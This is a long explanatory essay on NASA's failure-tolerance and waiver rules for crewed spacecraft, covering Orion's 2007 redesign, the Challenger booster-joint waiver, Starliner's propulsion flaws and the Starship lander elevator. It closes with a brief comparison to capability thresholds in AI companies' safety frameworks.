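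NASA's human-rating standard lists rescue among the ways of keeping a crew alive but does not require it. A lander can also meet its loss-of-crew threshold without a rescue capability, and New Space Economy reports that current estimates put SpaceX's Starship lander within the limits. The benefit of rescue depends on how often crews would be stranded alive. Suppose the risk of losing a crew at the Moon is 1 in 40, half of it comes from stranding, and a rescue would succeed half the time. A rescue capability would then lower the risk to about 1 in 53, but NASA might save more lives by spending the same money on a more reliable lander.

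A decision like this needs good estimates of how long a stranded crew could survive, and the Inspector General found NASA's analyses lacking. According to Gizmodo, NASA usually performs them late in a lander's design, when they are more useful for identifying risks than for changing the hardware. They also cover the immediate catastrophe but not how the crew would survive afterwards.

NASA agreed to update the analyses of how a stranded crew might survive, according to *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026). This was one of the report's two safety recommendations. The other was to review what NASA had learned from manual control on Crew Dragon, and the remaining three recommendations concerned contract management. None of the five was to develop a rescue capability.

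As of late October 2026, NASA does not appear to have changed its position on rescue, but it has changed the missions. Under its October plan, the Starship lander would meet Orion in Earth orbit and push it to the Moon, so the crew would travel out with two spacecraft docked together. A similar arrangement saved the Apollo 13 crew, who used their lander as a lifeboat, though its value for Artemis would depend on which systems failed. It would not help a crew whose lander failed on the lunar surface.

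The best protection for that crew is a lander that has already taken off from the Moon and reached orbit. In March, NASA required Starship's uncrewed test to include a lunar liftoff, but not a return to orbit. Blue Origin, which is developing the other lander, planned to reach orbit in its test. Neither company had to demonstrate the whole sequence of ascent, return and docking.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was still worried about this on 22 October. *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (Smith, 2026) reports that panel member Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut, described the required test as one uncrewed landing followed by an engine restart, and said abort options would be more limited than on Apollo. The panel planned to recommend that NASA re-examine the objectives of the first landing mission (Artemis IV) and possibly the design of the whole system.

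The next day, NASA officials said they would wait as long as possible to choose between the two landers, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*. NASA still requires each company to complete an uncrewed demonstration before its lander carries a crew to the surface.

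## How the minimum fell from two failures to one

The 2008 revision that gave NASA's abort requirement its present wording also lowered the minimum number of failures a crewed system must tolerate from two to one. NASA made the change while Constellation's engineers were trying to make the Orion capsule light enough to launch. The agency may have replaced a crude rule with better analysis, or it may have relaxed a rule that its vehicle could not meet.

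### Four versions of the rule

*NASA's Human Rating Requirements* reproduces the rule as it stood in four years. The first version comes from the Johnson Space Center, and the others are successive editions of the NPR.

| Year | What the rule required | What it left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Systems essential for crew safety tolerate two failures, or one where two is not practical | When two is impractical |
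| 2003 | No two failures may cause death or permanent disability | Almost nothing about the number of failures |
| 2005 | The same, with exceptions where failure tolerance is impractical, where more of it would no longer reduce risk, or where engineers design for minimum risk | Whether the case for an exception is good enough |
| 2008 | Systems tolerate at least one failure, and a design and safety analysis determines whether they need to tolerate more | Everything above one failure, and whether a backup should be a copy or a different design |

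The 1998 version already let a program tolerate only one failure in some cases, so two was a firm minimum only from 2003 to 2005. The slides give no lower limit for the 2005 exceptions, so a program with a good enough case could presumably have flown a part with no backup, as it can today.

The 2005 and 2008 versions differ mainly in what happens when the analysis is inconclusive. Suppose a capsule has 40 critical functions. Engineers can show that a second backup is worth having for ten of them and worthless for 20, but they can't tell for the other ten. Under the 2005 rule, the capsule gets 20 second backups, because nobody can justify leaving out the doubtful ones. Under the 2008 rule, it probably gets ten. Formally, a program has to justify whatever level of failure tolerance it chooses, but on Orion the engineers who wanted a second backup had to make the case for it.

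NASA also lowered the minimum for operator errors. In 2005 a system had to tolerate two inadvertent actions, or one combined with a failure, and in 2008 it had to tolerate only one inadvertent action. The rulebook shrank from about 59 technical requirements in 2003 to 51 in 2005 and 32 in 2008, while NASA asked programs for more analysis of their own designs. The 2008 rule was stricter in one respect, because a program could no longer count an ascent abort as a backup.

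### Rockets designed for satellites

The Orbital Space Plane was the first program to have trouble with the 2003 wording. Its two rockets, the Atlas V and Delta IV, were designed to carry satellites. NASA had developed the Saturn V and the Shuttle exclusively for human flight, so it could specify their redundancy before they were built. NASA would have had to pay for a redesign to add backups throughout an existing rocket, and each change would have made the crewed version less like the one that had proved reliable in satellite launches.

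NASA had launched crews on existing rockets before. In Mercury and Gemini, its first two crewed programs, astronauts flew on converted missiles. NASA added some redundancy and ran a program to remind the people who built the rockets that lives depended on their work.

Mercury and Gemini flew 16 crewed missions without losing a crew in flight, but that is too few to show that the rockets were safe. The better argument for using an existing rocket is that its satellite launches, which put no one at risk, show how often it fails. But the Atlas V and Delta IV first flew in 2002, so in 2003 they had only a short flight record.

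NASA never built the Orbital Space Plane, but it drew on the program's experience for the 2005 revision, including the three exceptions. A program now started from tolerance of two failures and gave reasons for each exclusion.

### Constellation's strict reading

Constellation began the same year the rule was revised. Its engineers could have used the exceptions freely, but according to the slides they applied a "very strict" interpretation of the two-failure requirement.

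NASA's *Constellation Program Lessons Learned Volume I* (2011) suggests a reason. The board that investigated the Columbia accident had criticized NASA for treating permanent waivers as normal. NASA staff came to see any waiver as a bad sign, and their training after the accident reinforced this. Congress and the safety panel were also watching how often the agency used waivers. Yet NASA had required Constellation to record every adaptation of a requirement as a waiver or deviation.

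There were many requirements to adapt. Orion's main contract imposed design and construction specifications from 75 NASA documents, and one of them, a soldering standard, contained 391 mandatory statements. An exception written into the failure rule was not a waiver, and NASA does not say that the stigma caused the strict reading. But engineers who had learned to avoid asking for relief were probably reluctant to ask for it here too.

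Constellation's engineers also objected to the two-failure requirement on technical grounds, because a second backup had added very little reliability in historical launcher data. But those data came from rockets, and the vehicle that most needed the requirement relaxed was a spacecraft.

### How Orion lost weight

Orion's mass was limited by what its rocket, Ares I, could lift and what its parachutes could land. According to *Orion Systems Engineering Lessons Learned* (Do, 2009), a set of slides for an MIT course, engineers found in the first half of 2007 that Ares I could not get Orion's design at the time into orbit. In early 2008 they found that Ares I had a vibration problem, and every solution added mass to the rocket, which left less for the capsule.

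The two-failure rule made the problem worse. A "string" is a complete chain of equipment that can do a job alone. Tolerating two failures takes three strings if a failed string goes dead. It can take four if a failed string might send wrong commands, because once a three-string system has lost one string, a second failure leaves one good string and one bad one, with no majority to follow. Orion's systems had three or four separate strings each, and every string needed its own power and cooling.

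At a major design review, NASA asked every Orion subsystem team to redo its design with mass and power as the main measures. *Saving spaceship Orion* (Harris, 2007) describes the result, the Zero Base Vehicle, from internal program documents. Engineers reduced the number of failures Orion could tolerate to one in equipment that the crew's lives depended on, and to zero in equipment needed only for the mission to succeed. Teams then proposed "buy-backs", capabilities they thought the spacecraft needed after all, which Orion's future operators helped to identify.

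In Do's slightly different account, the starting design tolerated no failures, so even the first backup had to be justified. Harris quotes the program's own account, which also fits NASA's slides better, so most critical systems probably kept one backup throughout. Do also reports that the exercise revealed many safety-critical areas that the written requirements did not explicitly cover.

Skip Hatfield, who managed the Orion project, explained the new approach to reporters, probably in 2007. According to Defense Daily, he said two backups for every critical system had become "almost a dogma". Managers told the teams to assume one backup and then asked what each system weighed. Analysts meanwhile used probabilistic risk assessments and fault trees to look for weak points in the lighter design. Sometimes they found that a system needed the second backup. More often, Hatfield said, the team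 found a simpler and much lighter way to do the job in an emergency.

Removing one string often saved more than its own weight. With fewer electronic boxes, the spacecraft used less power, so it could have smaller solar arrays and lighter power equipment. It also produced less heat, so its radiators could be smaller.

### What replaced the second backup

For some teams, the amount of redundancy required came to depend partly on the calculated probability of losing the crew. Orion's guidance and navigation engineers had previously worked to an absolute requirement to tolerate two failures for crew safety and one for mission success. Now they had to tolerate one failure for crew safety, and to add redundancy only where they needed it to meet their share of the limits on the probability of losing the crew or the mission. Suppose their share was two crews lost in every 10,000 missions. If analysts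 estimated three for a two-string design, the team would have to add a string or improve the parts. If they estimated one, the team could keep the design as it was.

The avionics were among the systems that still tolerated two failures, which is sensible because so many other systems depend on them. NASA's *Avionics and Software* says that the primary flight computers on today's Orion operate all the spacecraft's systems, including power, communications and propulsion.

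In critical systems that had to tolerate only one failure, designers used cross-strapping to allow some degraded operation after a second. Suppose a job needs a sensor, a computer and a valve driver, and the capsule carries two of each. If they form two separate strings, the first failure disables a whole string, and the job then ends if any of the three units in the other string fails. With cross-strapping, either sensor can feed either computer, and either computer can command either driver. After the first failure, the job then ends only if the failed unit's twin, one of the five remaining units, also fails.

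The next table compares these layouts with a third string, assuming that each unit fails once in 100 missions and the connections never fail.

| Layout | Number of units | Failures per million missions, if units fail independently | Failures per million missions, if a tenth of unit failures have a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate strings | 6 | 882 | 3,711 |
| Two cross-strapped strings | 6 | 300 | 3,239 |
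| Three separate strings | 9 | 26 | 3,016 |

If units fail independently, the third string is by far the best option. If a tenth of failures have a common cause, cross-strapping gives about two-thirds of the benefit of a third string without adding a unit. However, real connections add some weight, and a short circuit in one string may spread through them to the other.

Orion's engineers also planned backups that did less than the primary system but needed less equipment. According to Harris, one was an emergency return mode for a crew who had lost active cooling or computer control. For reentry, NASA's slides show a series of modes, from normal guided flight down to a ballistic entry that the crew could fly by hand. The engineers checked these modes against failures such as a common cause disabling all the gyroscopes or the computer losing track of the capsule's position.

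### What happened to the risk

Hatfield said the capsule's target weight was about 19,000 pounds (8,600 kg), though he expected it to end up a little heavier. He said the redesign would "absolutely not" make Orion less safe, because the project was keeping the same overall safety targets. Keeping the targets does not guarantee this, since a design can become riskier and still meet them.

NASA later went further, concluding in its lessons from Constellation that the new process made Orion safer and more reliable than a rule-based approach could have. According to NASA, the original, rule-based Orion was too heavy, and the new process reduced its mass and improved its ability to minimize the loss-of-crew probability.

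NASA gives no figures for this improvement, and no matching estimates from before and after the redesign appear to be public. *Constellation Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* describes a starting point, a pilot study from early 2006 that modeled a whole lunar mission, from the launch of separate cargo and crew vessels to the return to Earth. But an estimate from that study would be comparable with a later one only if analysts had used the same mission, data and assumptions for both.

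### Did NASA bend the rule to fit the capsule?

The dates suggest that it did. Engineers cut Orion back to tolerance of one failure in 2007, while the 2005 rule still started from two, and NASA changed the rule in 2008. Managers set the one-backup assumption first and left the analysts to find out where it was unsafe. NASA itself lists early lessons from Orion among the reasons for the revision. In its report for 2007, the safety panel was concerned that schedule pressure was making Constellation develop its requirements and decide how to implement them at the same time, according to SpaceNews. When these overlap, there is an obvious temptation to write the requirement around the design. (The panel also praised the program's early analysis of hazards and risks.)

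The alternative explanation is that NASA moved redundancy to where it reduced risk most. If the agency had only wanted a lighter capsule, it would have had little reason to restore the second backup in systems that were heavy and used a lot of power, such as the avionics. Constellation's engineers also used a similar method from the start on Altair, the planned lunar lander. They designed the smallest vehicle that could perform the mission, then added whatever did most for safety and reliability. Altair did not begin as an overweight two-failure design, so at least some engineers must have thought the method was better in its own right. But every kilogram matters on a lunar lander too, so saving weight may also have been a motive there.

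The 2005 exceptions are weak evidence that Orion didn't need a new rule. One of them covered cases where more failure tolerance would no longer reduce risk, and the program believed this was true of many of its third strings. The program could have kept the old rule and argued for an exception in each case. Changing the rule spared it those arguments and the stigma of making them.

Both explanations can be true. The evidence that weight prompted the redesign is strong, but a change made to save weight is not necessarily dangerous. The original Orion was too heavy for its rocket, so keeping every third string would have meant cutting something else. Harris reports that engineers were also considering removing the landing airbags and replacing the launch abort system's solid-fuel motors. A third string in a reliable system might well have protected the crew less than the airbags or those motors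 did.

NASA's claim that Orion became safer is harder to accept without figures, partly because the program used risk models both to choose the design and to judge the result. If the units have an undiscovered flaw, a third unit can prevent far more crew losses than the model predicts. If analysts believe that each unit fails once in 1,000 missions, they will calculate that removing the third would lose about one more crew per million missions. If each unit really fails once in 50, removing it would lose nearly 400 more, even when the failures are independent.

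Tests are the best way to find such flaws, but Constellation was cutting them. Its planned budget for 2006 to 2020 fell from about $115 billion to $71 billion, and NASA reports that the program reduced its efforts to mitigate risks as its reserves ran out. *First Crewed Flight* (Noriega, Arceneaux et al., 2011), written by former Constellation staff, says the program had to shrink its test plans at least once a year. It argues that NASA's human-rating requirements were too vague to protect those plans. Managers could interpret the requirements broadly enough to call a test non-critical, which made it an easy target for cuts. Constellation could therefore expect less evidence each year, even though a rule that relies more on analysis needs better evidence.

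This is compatible with NASA's lessons from the program, although those recommend that designers focus on overall mission success instead of compliance with "design rules". Jennifer Rhatigan edited that document and co-wrote *First Crewed Flight*, both in 2011. A program can choose how many backups to carry and still have a fixed list of tests that it may not cut. Noriega and colleagues recommend such a list, which they call "incompressible", and say that Constellation had not finished its own by its preliminary design review.

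The Technical Authorities had to approve a program's compliance at each of five milestones, according to Shivers in *NASA Space Safety Standards and Procedures for Human Rating Requirements*, so they could reject a weak case for a single backup. However, they would have judged that case largely on the program's own models and tests.

The redesign was probably a sensible choice for Orion, because its rocket could lift only a limited mass. The case for lowering the minimum for every future vehicle is weaker, because it relied on launcher data that may not apply to long missions and on experience with one capsule whose risk figures NASA has not published.

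### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be loss-of-crew estimates for Orion before and after the redesign, made with the same model for the same mission and reported with their uncertainties. A lower estimate for the new design would support NASA's claim, and the support would be stronger if the new design still looked safer when analysts assumed higher failure rates and more common-cause failures than the program had expected.

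The list of buy-backs would show how the program chose its backups if the records gave the mass of each one removed or restored and its effect on risk. If Orion kept the backups that reduced risk most per kilogram, NASA moved redundancy to where it did the most good. Weight or some other pressure overrode the analysis if managers refused backups that reduced risk more per kilogram than the ones they kept, or if they rejected a request that analysts considered necessary to meet the safety target.

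Drafts of the 2008 rule, with reviewers' comments, would show whether the proposal for a one-failure minimum came before or after Orion's weight crisis, and whether safety officials objected.

Little of this seems to be public. The documents behind Harris's article were in the subscription section of the website that published it. Noriega and colleagues say they did not cite many of Constellation's meeting minutes and decision packages because these were not readily available in the open literature. Orion won't fly often enough to settle the question either.

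## Waivers, exceptions and violations found late

After Orion's redesign, NASA lowered the minimum failure tolerance for every future vehicle. A program that wants relief for only one part must request a waiver unless the rule already exempts that part.

### How a program gets a waiver

The program manager makes the request in writing, stating which requirement the program will not meet, why, and what danger remains. A Technical Authority from outside the program judges the engineering case. If the waiver adds to the danger for the crew, NASA's general rules on safety risk also call for the consent of the people who will face it, or of an official who speaks for them. Only then can the program manager accept the risk. (NASA calls the relief a "deviation" if it grants it before the requirement takes formal effect in a program, and a "waiver" if it grants it afterwards.)

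A program lists its waivers in its certification file, but that list can't include a violation nobody has noticed. It may also omit a design that managers accepted while engineers still had doubts about it, because the design may meet every written requirement.

### The Shuttle's booster joints

The best-documented waiver concerns the joints in the Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, one of which leaked and destroyed Challenger in January 1986. The Shuttle predated the present human-rating rules, but its June 1977 program requirements included a similar rule that subsystems be at least "fail-safe", meaning they could sustain a failure and still end the mission successfully. The rule exempted primary structure, heat protection and pressure vessels. NASA evidently did not think this exemption covered the seals in a booster's casing, since it went through the waiver process for them.

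Each booster had four steel casings connected by three "field joints". Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint, and putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from them. The secondary ring was supposed to seal the joint if the primary ring failed. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA's contractor, Morton Thiokol, based the design on the Air Force's Titan III rocket, which had one ring per joint. To make room for the second ring, Thiokol lengthened part of the joint, which made it bend more under pressure, and this bending later made the secondary ring unreliable.

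Engineers discovered the bending in 1977, when they filled a casing with water under pressure. They had expected the pressure to close the joint, but the joint opened by up to 0.052 inches and loosened its grip on the rings. In October, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. A January 1979 Marshall memo warned that the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal completely. Thiokol did not believe the movement would cause significant problems, and the basic design stayed the same.

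In November 1980, NASA listed the joint as "Criticality 1R", its category for equipment that has a backup but could kill the crew if the backup failed too. But according to the same entry, nobody could verify that the backup worked once the pressure passed about 40% of the maximum expected in operation. After more tests in 1982, Marshall's managers concluded that the secondary ring no longer worked as a backup above that pressure. On 17 December they changed the listing to "Criticality 1", which meant that a leak past one ring could destroy the vehicle.

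### What the waiver claimed

The joint no longer met the fail-safe rule. The Commission found that Glynn Lunney, the Shuttle program manager, approved the new listing after a phone call with Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall. Some organizations at the Johnson Space Center had agreed in writing, but the program's control board did not meet. Lunney then signed the waiver request, and L. Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, approved it on 28 March 1983. The next Shuttle flew a week later. Two officials said in interviews that NASA approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied this.

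Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, wrote the technical justification. He argued that the joint was safe with one working ring because the Titan's joints had a good record and the Shuttle's own joint had passed leak tests, pressure tests and test firings. He also cited a measurement suggesting that the secondary ring would stay in place, which contradicted the new listing.

The Commission's account of the waiver includes no calculated probability. The case for the waiver relied on tests and on the joint's limited similarity to the Titan's. The Titan's insulation fitted tightly across the joint, so its ring was not intended to take the full force of the gas, whereas the Shuttle's rings were. In 1984 the chief engineer of another booster contractor told Mulloy that the Titan had flown more than a thousand such joints without a failure, but he thought the Shuttle's joint was more likely to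 fail.

Even if the Titan's record of a thousand successes had applied fully to the Shuttle, it would have shown with 95% confidence only that a joint fails less than about once in 330 uses. A Shuttle launch used six field joints, so the record was compatible with a risk of about 1 in 56 per launch.

The officials responsible for the waiver also didn't quite believe its premise. Lunney told the Commission that he had expected both rings to work unless the parts of a joint fit together unusually badly, and Mulloy thought much the same. This qualification appeared in neither the listing nor the waiver, so NASA had formally accepted a joint with one reliable seal while its managers assumed it nearly always had two. Weeks recalled that people in the program regarded the boosters as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had".

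Other senior people did not know the backup was in doubt. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, said that if he had known in 1982, he would have insisted on starting a design change right away.

### What later flights showed

NASA recovered most of the boosters after launch, so engineers could see what had happened to the O-rings. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had originally expected hot gas to touch the rings.

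| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas eroded 0.053 inches of a primary ring in a field joint | Reviewers did not discuss it before the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Gas eroded primary rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Managers accepted the possibility of more erosion |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Gas got past the primary rings in two field joints, and heat reached a secondary ring | Managers accepted the risk, citing "limited exposure and redundancy" |
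| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and its secondary ring lost 0.032 inches | Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each later flight |
| 61-A, October 1985 | Gas got past rings in two field joints | Top-level reviewers did not hear of it before the next flight |

After 41-B, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring. It also found in a test that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, which left a margin of about 5%. The calculation assumed that the primary ring would seal, but on 51-B it did not, and the ring lost almost twice the calculated maximum. Thiokol had calculated a physical margin, not the probability that a joint would fail.

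Some of the damage came from the leak test. Before launch, workers pumped air between the two rings, which could blow holes in the putty. During launch, those holes let jets of hot gas reach the primary ring. NASA found damage in a field joint on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights after it raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. For nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the pressure increased. NASA and Thiokol knew this but kept the higher pressure, because at lower pressure the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing.

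The rings also worked badly in the cold. In 1985, Thiokol tested how well a compressed ring followed the metal as the metal moved away:

- At 100°F (38°C) the ring stayed in contact.
- At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds.
- At 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

Thiokol told Marshall that the secondary ring had only a slight chance of holding if it had to take over more than about a third of a second after ignition. The joints on Challenger's last flight were at 31°F (−1°C).

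On the night before that launch, managers compared temperatures only for flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern, but one appears when the undamaged flights are included. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in their field joints, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cutoff between cold and warm was chosen after seeing the data. But NASA already had the figures, and a simple calculation like this would have given managers a reason not to launch.

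### Why the waiver did not stop flights

A waiver is permission to fly, so new damage would have stopped the flights only if somebody had withdrawn the waiver or made it conditional. The Commission describes no expiry date and no level of damage that would have triggered a new decision. Reviewers instead asked whether the latest damage was within past experience, a practice Feynman called "a kind of Russian roulette", and past experience came to include worse and worse damage.

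Managers also kept relying on the backup. They cited "redundancy" when they accepted the damage from 51-C, nearly two years after NASA had waived the redundancy requirement. Some tracking documents at Thiokol and Marshall still listed the joint as 1R long after its classification had changed.

The launch constraint should have been a stronger barrier. Under Marshall's definition, a serious problem constrained launches until engineers had resolved it or could explain why it would not happen on the next flight. But Mulloy, who had imposed the constraint, could also waive it, and he did so for six flights in a row. He treated the constraint as a duty to present the latest data at each flight review. The constraint was in Marshall's problem report on the nozzle joint, and the report on the field joints, the type that failed on Challenger, had no matching one.

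Senior Shuttle managers outside Marshall apparently did not know about the constraint. On 23 January 1986, staff marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake. Challenger launched five days later with no record that anyone had waived the constraint for that flight.

Under the current process, a Technical Authority would have to examine a waiver request like the one in 1983, and might notice that the managers' confidence depended on a backup listed on the form as unreliable. That review would have helped less in 1984 and 1985, unless the new damage had forced someone to reopen the waiver.

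### Starliner's deorbit burn

Boeing's Starliner violated a failure-tolerance requirement for years before anyone noticed. Its propulsion system had to be able to complete the deorbit burn, the engine firing that slows the spacecraft enough to leave orbit and return to Earth, after any two failures. It could not, according to the space news site SpaceQ's report on NASA's investigation of the first crewed flight. The flaw had existed since early in development, but engineers found it only shortly before that flight, which launched on 5 June 2024.

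The two-failure requirement probably came from the space station's rules for docked vehicles, because the crew may need a docked capsule to get home in an emergency.

In May 2024, Starliner had a small leak of helium, the gas that pushes propellant to the thrusters. NASA postponed the launch several times while engineers studied the leak and checked the rest of the propulsion system. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA, Boeing, ULA Decide to Proceed with Starliner CFT on June 1*, Steve Stich, NASA's Commercial Crew manager, then announced that the leak investigation had led engineers to a separate "design vulnerability".

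*'It's so complicated'* describes three certified ways for Starliner to perform the burn, using two of its larger maneuvering engines, four of them, or eight of its smaller thrusters. The thrusters are in housings called doghouses, and helium reaches them through sets of pipes called manifolds. If two neighboring doghouses each lost a manifold, the capsule could no longer fire eight small thrusters together. Accounts differ on how much capability would remain. Stich said the capsule would have no redundancy for the burn, while Roulette wrote for Reuters that an unlikely series of problems could leave it unable to return safely.

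It is not clear exactly how reviewers missed this. They may have only counted the methods. Three ways to do a job look like tolerance of two failures, but they tolerate fewer if they share equipment. The investigation's broader findings would also help explain the oversight. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, investigators criticized Boeing's systems engineering, the work of making sure the parts of a design function together. They also found that NASA's "hands-off approach" early in the program had left the agency without enough knowledge of the spacecraft.

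Two months before the discovery, NASA and Boeing had argued that their reviews had not missed anything, according to The Space Review.

The flaw may also have affected Starliner's risk estimate. NASA found in August 2019 that Starliner met the limit of 1 in 270, almost five years before engineers identified the flaw. The risk model therefore probably included backups that would not have been available in some cases. The effect on the estimate may have been small. But the same misunderstanding of the design could have gone into both the failure-tolerance review and the risk model, so neither would have exposed the error in the other.

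### What NASA did before the launch

NASA, Boeing and Aerojet Rocketdyne, which made the thrusters, developed another way to leave orbit. Starliner would use four small thrusters instead of eight and split the maneuver into two burns.

Officials also stressed that the problem was unlikely to arise. Stich called it "a pretty diabolical case", and Flying's *Boeing, NASA Take Calculated Risk with Upcoming Starliner Launch* reports that 0.77% of the possible combinations of failures in the propulsion system would cause it. That figure is not the probability of losing the crew. If a system can fail in 1,000 equally likely combinations and eight of them prevent the burn, those eight will account for 0.8% of failures. But they could account for far more if one flaw tends to damage neighboring manifolds together.

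Before the flight, SpaceNews reported Stich as saying that NASA was confident from its analysis that the leak did not have a common cause. Seven of the eight helium manifolds in Starliner's service module leaked during the mission. According to SpaceQ, the most probable causes were seals made of a material that the oxidizer degraded and seals that fitted poorly. A leaking manifold can still supply helium, so seven leaks were much less serious than seven lost manifolds. But the leaks seem to have had a common cause. If they did, the share of failure combinations that were dangerous was a poor guide to how likely those combinations were.

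It is unclear whether NASA signed a waiver for the deorbit burn before launch. It may not have needed one if the new method restored tolerance of two failures. NASA also does not appear to have used a loss-of-crew probability to justify the gap. Officials used the 0.77% figure to help explain why they considered the problem remote, but that does not show that NASA formally accepted less redundancy because the calculated risk was low.

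### Thruster problems that NASA had accepted

NASA flew the crew on Starliner despite knowing about a different weakness in its propulsion. Tests before the first uncrewed test flight, in 2019, showed that the thrusters might get hotter than engineers had qualified them to withstand. Thrusters failed on that flight and again on the second uncrewed flight, in 2022. Jared Isaacman, the NASA Administrator, said in February 2026 that the investigations of those flights had often stopped short of the direct cause or had accepted a problem as an unexplained anomaly.

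NASA accepted the risk of more thruster problems on the crewed flight. The investigators' report, quoted in The Space Review, says NASA did so "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues" and in effect misjudged how serious they were. The report criticizes NASA for misunderstanding the danger, not for using a calculated probability to override a rule.

Starliner had enough thrusters to lose some safely, but heat can affect several at once. Five failed as the capsule approached the station, leaving it unable to move forward and with less control over where it pointed. It could dock only because four of the five came back into use. The investigators praised the decision to go ahead with docking, because backing away or returning to Earth immediately could have made the thruster problems worse.

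### Why Starliner returned empty

The two astronauts, Suni Williams and Butch Wilmore, had expected a mission of 8 to 14 days. NASA says in its summary of the investigation that it reviewed the flight data and ran ground tests before deciding to bring Starliner back without them. The capsule left in September 2024, and the astronauts came home on a Crew Dragon the following March.

That summary does not give a loss-of-crew probability for the return or the number of further failures the capsule could have tolerated. Failure tolerance mattered, since the concern was that more thruster failures could leave the crew without control. But neither kind of requirement could settle the question while engineers did not fully understand the thrusters. Any probability would have depended on a guess about how likely the failures were to recur, and counting the working thrusters would have given little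 indication of whether several might fail together again.

The investigators found that NASA and Boeing evaluated risk differently. Some people felt NASA had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Others thought managers presented the data too optimistically. One interviewee said arguing against them felt like "pushing a rock uphill", and others described yelling in meetings.

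During the return, a thruster failed in the crew module, the part that would have carried the astronauts. The leading theory is that leftover propellant reacted with carbon dioxide to form an acid that corroded the thruster. This left only one thruster to control the capsule in that direction, and the investigators concluded that losing it would have killed a crew. The remaining thruster kept working and the capsule landed safely, so redundancy protected Starliner from a failure separate from the ones that had prompted the decision.

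NASASpaceflight (2026) argues that this failure showed NASA was right to keep the astronauts on the station. Starliner landed safely, so they would probably have survived on it, but it was still reasonable to avoid a vehicle whose failures engineers couldn't yet explain, especially when another was available.

NASA has since classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which covers high costs and loss of control as well as deaths. Charlie Precourt of the safety panel said declaring a mishap soon after Starliner docked would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide how the crew came home. Isaacman said NASA will not fly another crew on Starliner until it understands and corrects the technical causes and the propulsion system is fully qualified.

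### The lunar lander's elevator

NASA has identified a possible failure-tolerance problem in SpaceX's Starship lunar lander while the vehicle is still in development. NASA plans for two astronauts to live for about a week in a cabin high up in the 171-foot (52-meter) lander and to take an elevator to the surface for moonwalks. The elevator sits about 115 feet (35 meters) above the ground. If it failed, the crew would have no other way back into the vehicle, according to the NASA Inspector General's March 2026 report, quoted by Spaceflight Now.

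The Inspector General discusses the elevator alongside the single-failure rule, which SpaceX is trying to meet by making the elevator robust and giving it redundant mechanisms. A second motor, for example, would help if the first burned out, but not if the platform jammed on a bent rail. The ground could add to the problem, since slopes near the lunar south pole reach 20 degrees and NASA's tilt requirement for the lander is only 8 degrees.

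NASA's lander program lists the elevator as a top risk and is working with SpaceX on other ways to get into the vehicle, but does not appear to have described them publicly. Blue Origin's lander largely avoids the problem because its crew will use stairs to reach the surface six feet below.

Testing may not resolve this before astronauts depend on the elevator. NASA astronauts have tried a sub-scale mockup on Earth, but NASA does not require SpaceX to carry an elevator on its uncrewed landing, according to *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*. The Inspector General objected that this misses a chance to see how the elevator works on the Moon if the lander is tilted.

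As of the March report, the elevator was an open design risk. The Inspector General did not say that it had a waiver or that it broke the single-failure rule. NASA and SpaceX do not appear to have used the overall limit of 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon, or any other probability, to justify having only one way in. They may still add another route or decide that the redundant mechanisms are sufficient. If neither is practical, SpaceX would presumably need an exemption or a waiver.

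### A possible waiver for manual control

The Inspector General sees a waiver of another requirement as a more immediate possibility. NASA requires the crew to be able to control a lander manually in every phase of flight, but NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether Starship meets this requirement. If they haven't agreed on a solution by the critical design review, when the detailed design is largely fixed, automation may become the only way to land. SpaceX could then ask for a waiver to stay on schedule.

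NASA has already given SpaceX a waiver from the manual control requirement for Crew Dragon. The Inspector General argues against treating this as a precedent because SpaceX had flown the cargo version of Dragon for years before carrying people, whereas Starship will have no comparable record as a lunar lander. The 1983 waiver had a similar weakness, since it relied on the Titan's good record even though the Shuttle's joint worked differently.

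## Fixed requirements and risk estimates in AI oversight today

The companies that build the most capable AI models write most of their own safety requirements and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Like NASA, they combine fixed requirements with risk estimates. The fixed requirements usually apply once a model can do something dangerous, and most of the estimates are in words rather than numbers.

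Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a stated ability that triggers stated safeguards. Anthropic (2026) describes this as an "if-then" commitment. For example, if a model could help someone create a dangerous biological weapon, the company must have stricter protections against misuse and theft of the model. To apply the rule, the company has to decide whether the model has the ability and whether the safeguards are good enough, but it does not have to estimate how likely an attack is.

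OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three groups of tracked abilities: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two levels for each. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, so the safeguards must also cover its development. At both levels, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI does not define "sufficiently" with a number.

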